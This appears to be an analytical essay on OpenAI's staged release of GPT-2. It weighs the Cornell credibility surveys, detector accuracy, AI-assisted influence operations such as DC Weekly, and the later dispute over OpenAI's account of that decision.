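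After journalists exposed DC Weekly, the same operation quickly set up similar sites posing as newspapers from other American cities. Hackenburg and colleagues noted in their 2024 study that OpenAI had confirmed that several state-backed groups used its models in covert influence operations. Dash and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT was used to produce or reword propaganda in Rwanda, Russia, China and Iran. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert operations were reportedly also using AI to converse with members of the public.

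### Whether the danger was overstated

In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023 and found that 83.4% were at least somewhat concerned about AI spreading misinformation in the 2024 presidential election. People who followed AI news more often were more likely to be concerned, but having used AI tools made no clear difference.

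Researchers disagree about whether the concern is justified. Yan and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Simon, Altay and Mercier as arguing that it is overblown, and list the GPT-2 study among the works on the other side. Altay also co-authored the experiments on AI labels.

Sceptics have a good argument that people are hard to persuade. People mostly see political content that reinforces what they already think, and better writing does not change that. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* quotes the view that even high-quality personalised disinformation "would likely have a limited impact", but calls the evidence so far inconclusive. The lack of change in readers' opinions on immigration and the small benefit from personalisation both fit the sceptical view. DC Weekly also supports the sceptics, because its operators were already publishing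 plenty of copied articles before they used AI.

Those who take the danger more seriously can answer that copied text is easy to trace and carries the original writer's slant. AI let the operators of DC Weekly draw on mainstream and Russian-language sources, give every article the tone they wanted, and avoid wording that a search engine would match to the original. The experiments since 2024 also weaken the claim that AI-written arguments barely persuade people, at least on issues where opinions are not fixed.

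The remaining disagreement is mostly about attention. Cheap, credible text removes a real obstacle if writing was what held influence operations back, but more articles will achieve little if the hard part is getting people to read and care. Wack and colleagues counted the articles DC Weekly published and tested its writing on people paid to read it, so their results support the worry about production but don't show how many Americans the site influenced.

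## How the findings entered OpenAI's release decisions

OpenAI cited the Cornell research when it published models in August and November 2019. In August, OpenAI said the results had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but in November it said they made it "more inclined to release" the largest GPT-2.

### August: convincing text as a reason for caution

In its August post, OpenAI cited the first survey, in which 83% of respondents found the New York Times article credible and 72% found the best 355M story credible. The company was publishing the larger 774M model, which the survey had not tested, so the figures applied to it only by extrapolation.

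OpenAI also cited research on GROVER, a similar system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. GROVER's developers had found that the news it generated could seem more plausible than propaganda written by people.

Solaiman and colleagues say several things outweighed these concerns, including the scarcity of evidence of misuse, discussions with other researchers, and useful applications such as grammar correction and code completion. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to release the full model within a few months but said a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774M model, could change the plan.

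### November: a small step as a reason for release

By November Kreps and McCain had tested unselected stories and reported mean credibility scores of 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. OpenAI judged that the last increase "seems low". It did not set out its reasoning step by step, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's potential for misuse depends on how credible readers find its text.
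2. Anyone can already download the 774M model.
3. Readers find the 1.5B model's text barely more credible.
4. Releasing the 1.5B model therefore adds little risk.

OpenAI had changed its point of comparison since August, from a real newspaper to the previous model. Both conclusions can be true, because a model's text can be nearly as credible as a newspaper's and still only slightly more credible than its predecessor's. But a company that compares each model only with the one before can miss the cumulative increase. From 355M to 1.5B the score rose by 0.84, more than four times the increase in the last step. Five successive increases of 0.2 would each look harmless but add up to a full point. A fixed reference, such as a newspaper article, and a limit set in advance would guard against this, but the November scores came with neither.

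The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that more credible text leads to more misuse. Solaiman and colleagues themselves wrote that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse. They suggested considering how much time and expertise someone needs to produce text of a given quality with and without the model. Kreps and McCain did not measure time or expertise.

Readers' scores allow a rough estimate of the work needed to find convincing stories. Nineteen readers gave the 1.5B model a perfect score and another 19 gave it a 9, compared with 14 and 14 for the 774M model, or about 19% of readers against 14%. At those rates, a propagandist would have to read roughly 530 outputs from the larger model to find 100 stories of that standard, or 710 from the smaller one, so the larger model would save about a quarter of the reading. Chance could explain a gap of this size.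 Still, a small rise in the average score can understate the advantage to someone who publishes only the best stories.

The Cornell credibility scores also don't cover fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen texts, because readers saw only text from the model as OpenAI had trained it. The Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got text that was mostly consistent with each ideology. Solaiman and colleagues report that fine-tuning on narrow material also tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human.

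The credibility scores also don't measure how easily software can recognise the text. When GPT-2 chose among all possible next words, a simple detector built by OpenAI identified the smallest model's output with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%. Guessing would give 50%. A better detector, which OpenAI published with the full model, reached about 95%. In August the company had said that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. If errors were equally common on human and machine text, a platform checking a million human-written articles at 95% accuracy would wrongly flag 50,000.

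The evidence that the 1.5B model was "barely more credible" than the 774M model is also uncertain. With about 200 readers per model, the true difference could plausibly lie between −0.2 and +0.6. The upper end is almost as large as the 0.65 gap between the 355M and 774M models. Kreps and McCain expected the difference between the two largest models to become statistically significant with more respondents.

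### Reasons that did not depend on the survey

OpenAI also had other reasons to release the model. Other groups had published larger language models since August, and students at two universities had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

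These facts support release better than the credibility scores do. If people can download a comparable model elsewhere, withholding GPT-2 prevents little harm, however credible its text is. The possibility that others could replicate the model is a weaker argument, because Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. Many of them could not have trained such a model but could have downloaded one that someone else had published.

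OpenAI also relied on its monitoring of online forums, where discussion of misuse had declined by mid-May and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. The monitoring provided useful evidence about amateurs but not about state-backed groups, and the 774M model had been public for less than three months.

Finally, OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, even after others released larger models, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The survey therefore probably made an already likely decision easier. OpenAI did not say what score would have led it to withhold the model.

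### The score that changed

The scores that OpenAI cited differ from those in the journal article.

| Model | Mean reported in 2019 | Mean in the journal article |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 6.93 |

The mean for the 355M model rose by 0.58, while the other models' means hardly changed. Kreps and McCain gave a round figure of 200 readers per model in 2019, and the article has 203 for the 355M model. Three extra readers cannot explain the rise, because their scores would have had to total about 136, and three scores on a scale that ends at 10 can total at most 30.

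The authors may have recoded the answers, corrected an error or surveyed a new group. The change isn't explained in the *Appendix*'s account of the experiment or in the abstracts of the preprint and the article by Kreps and colleagues. The *Appendix*'s test of the full distributions fits the old mean but not the new one, so the authors may have run it on the earlier scores. The obvious way to investigate is to recalculate the means from the data they deposited at Harvard.

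The article's mean scores for the three models do not differ significantly, so the revised results no longer support OpenAI's statement that the 1.5B model scored significantly higher than the 355M model. The increase from 774M to 1.5B is still small, and OpenAI used that comparison to justify the release.

It also reduces the total rise in the index between the 355M and 1.5B models to 0.28, so the small steps had not yet added up to much. This is only partly reassuring, because the index may be a poor way to spot a more dangerous model if it barely changes when the number of parameters more than quadruples.

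### Critics and defenders of withholding GPT-2

The best-known protest against OpenAI's original decision was a 2019 open letter from The Gradient, an AI magazine, titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. The magazine accused the company of ending "its love affair with open source". Nolan (2025) writes in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that the letter argued the model's importance outweighed its risks. Other critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

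OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 also publicized the model to people who might abuse it. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the online talk about misusing GPT-2.

GROVER's makers gave a different reason for releasing large models, which was that defenders need them to detect fakes. Their own largest model recognised text from the GROVER family with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's own work weakens this argument. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and did better than a detector of similar size based on GPT-2. The detector had to be trained on samples of GPT-2's output, but a company can publish samples without publishing the model. OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May.

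Defenders of the caution could point out that GROVER's makers also held back their larger versions at first, and that Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, defended the decision in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). Critics had demanded the full model immediately, when nobody knew what its effects would be. Mowshowitz argued that the worries look silly now only because nothing happened.

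Mowshowitz also distinguished open from closed deployment, which shows a limit of the 2019 method. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. OpenAI could not recall a GPT-2 model once it had published it for download, though it could still delay the next one.

### The misuse OpenAI later encountered

From June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own servers, where it could monitor what customers did. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author, reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model, for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. OpenAI had not expected some kinds of misuse to be so prominent, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

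OpenAI had also expected long texts to be the main danger, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so it limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. In a pilot study, these limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts, which draw attention to misleading content or make it look popular, might be the greater risk.

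This makes the Cornell experiments look less central than they did in 2019. They tested whether readers believed whole news articles, and a spammer or someone posting one-line comments doesn't need a convincing article. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected among customers whose projects it reviewed, and a covert campaign had good reason to run a downloaded model instead. The operators of DC Weekly later used an OpenAI model to rewrite news articles, which shows that the original worry had some basis.

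### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI attributed its decision on GPT-2 to an outdated view. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers had to practise for the jump by treating weaker systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI wrote it had done with GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one.

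Brundage, who had by then left the company, objected publicly. Nolan quotes him as writing that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and he said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He was more concerned about the burden of proof, fearing that OpenAI was coming to treat worries as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

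Brundage was defending a policy he had helped to write, but the documents from 2019 support his account of it. OpenAI said it delayed the release because of the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, and in November it argued by comparing one model with the next. That argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI may still be right that it was more cautious than GPT-2 deserved, since a gradual release can be too slow and the harm it feared did not become visible.

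OpenAI seems to have softened the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the company "didn't release the model", while in the later text it "initially" didn't. The added word allows for the staged release, on which Brundage bases his objection.

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. Mowshowitz considers the method sound only if a company will "use it in part to figure out when to stop".

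### Persuasion in later release rules

OpenAI still counts personalised propaganda as misuse. It also says that anyone deciding whether to let others download a model's weights (its trained numbers) should consider how a malicious user might fine-tune the model. The 2019 credibility scores did not account for fine-tuning by malicious users.

OpenAI nevertheless removed persuasion from its formal release rules in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, had made persuasion one of four risks to measure before release. The company chose instead to deal with it through rules on how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Evidence like Cornell's thus became relevant to supervising a model already in use rather than to deciding whether to release it.

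Other developers treated persuasion differently. Anthropic set no threshold for it in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Testing for that requires measuring what people think and do after interacting with a model, as in the recent experiments on persuasive conversations, and not only how believable they find an article.
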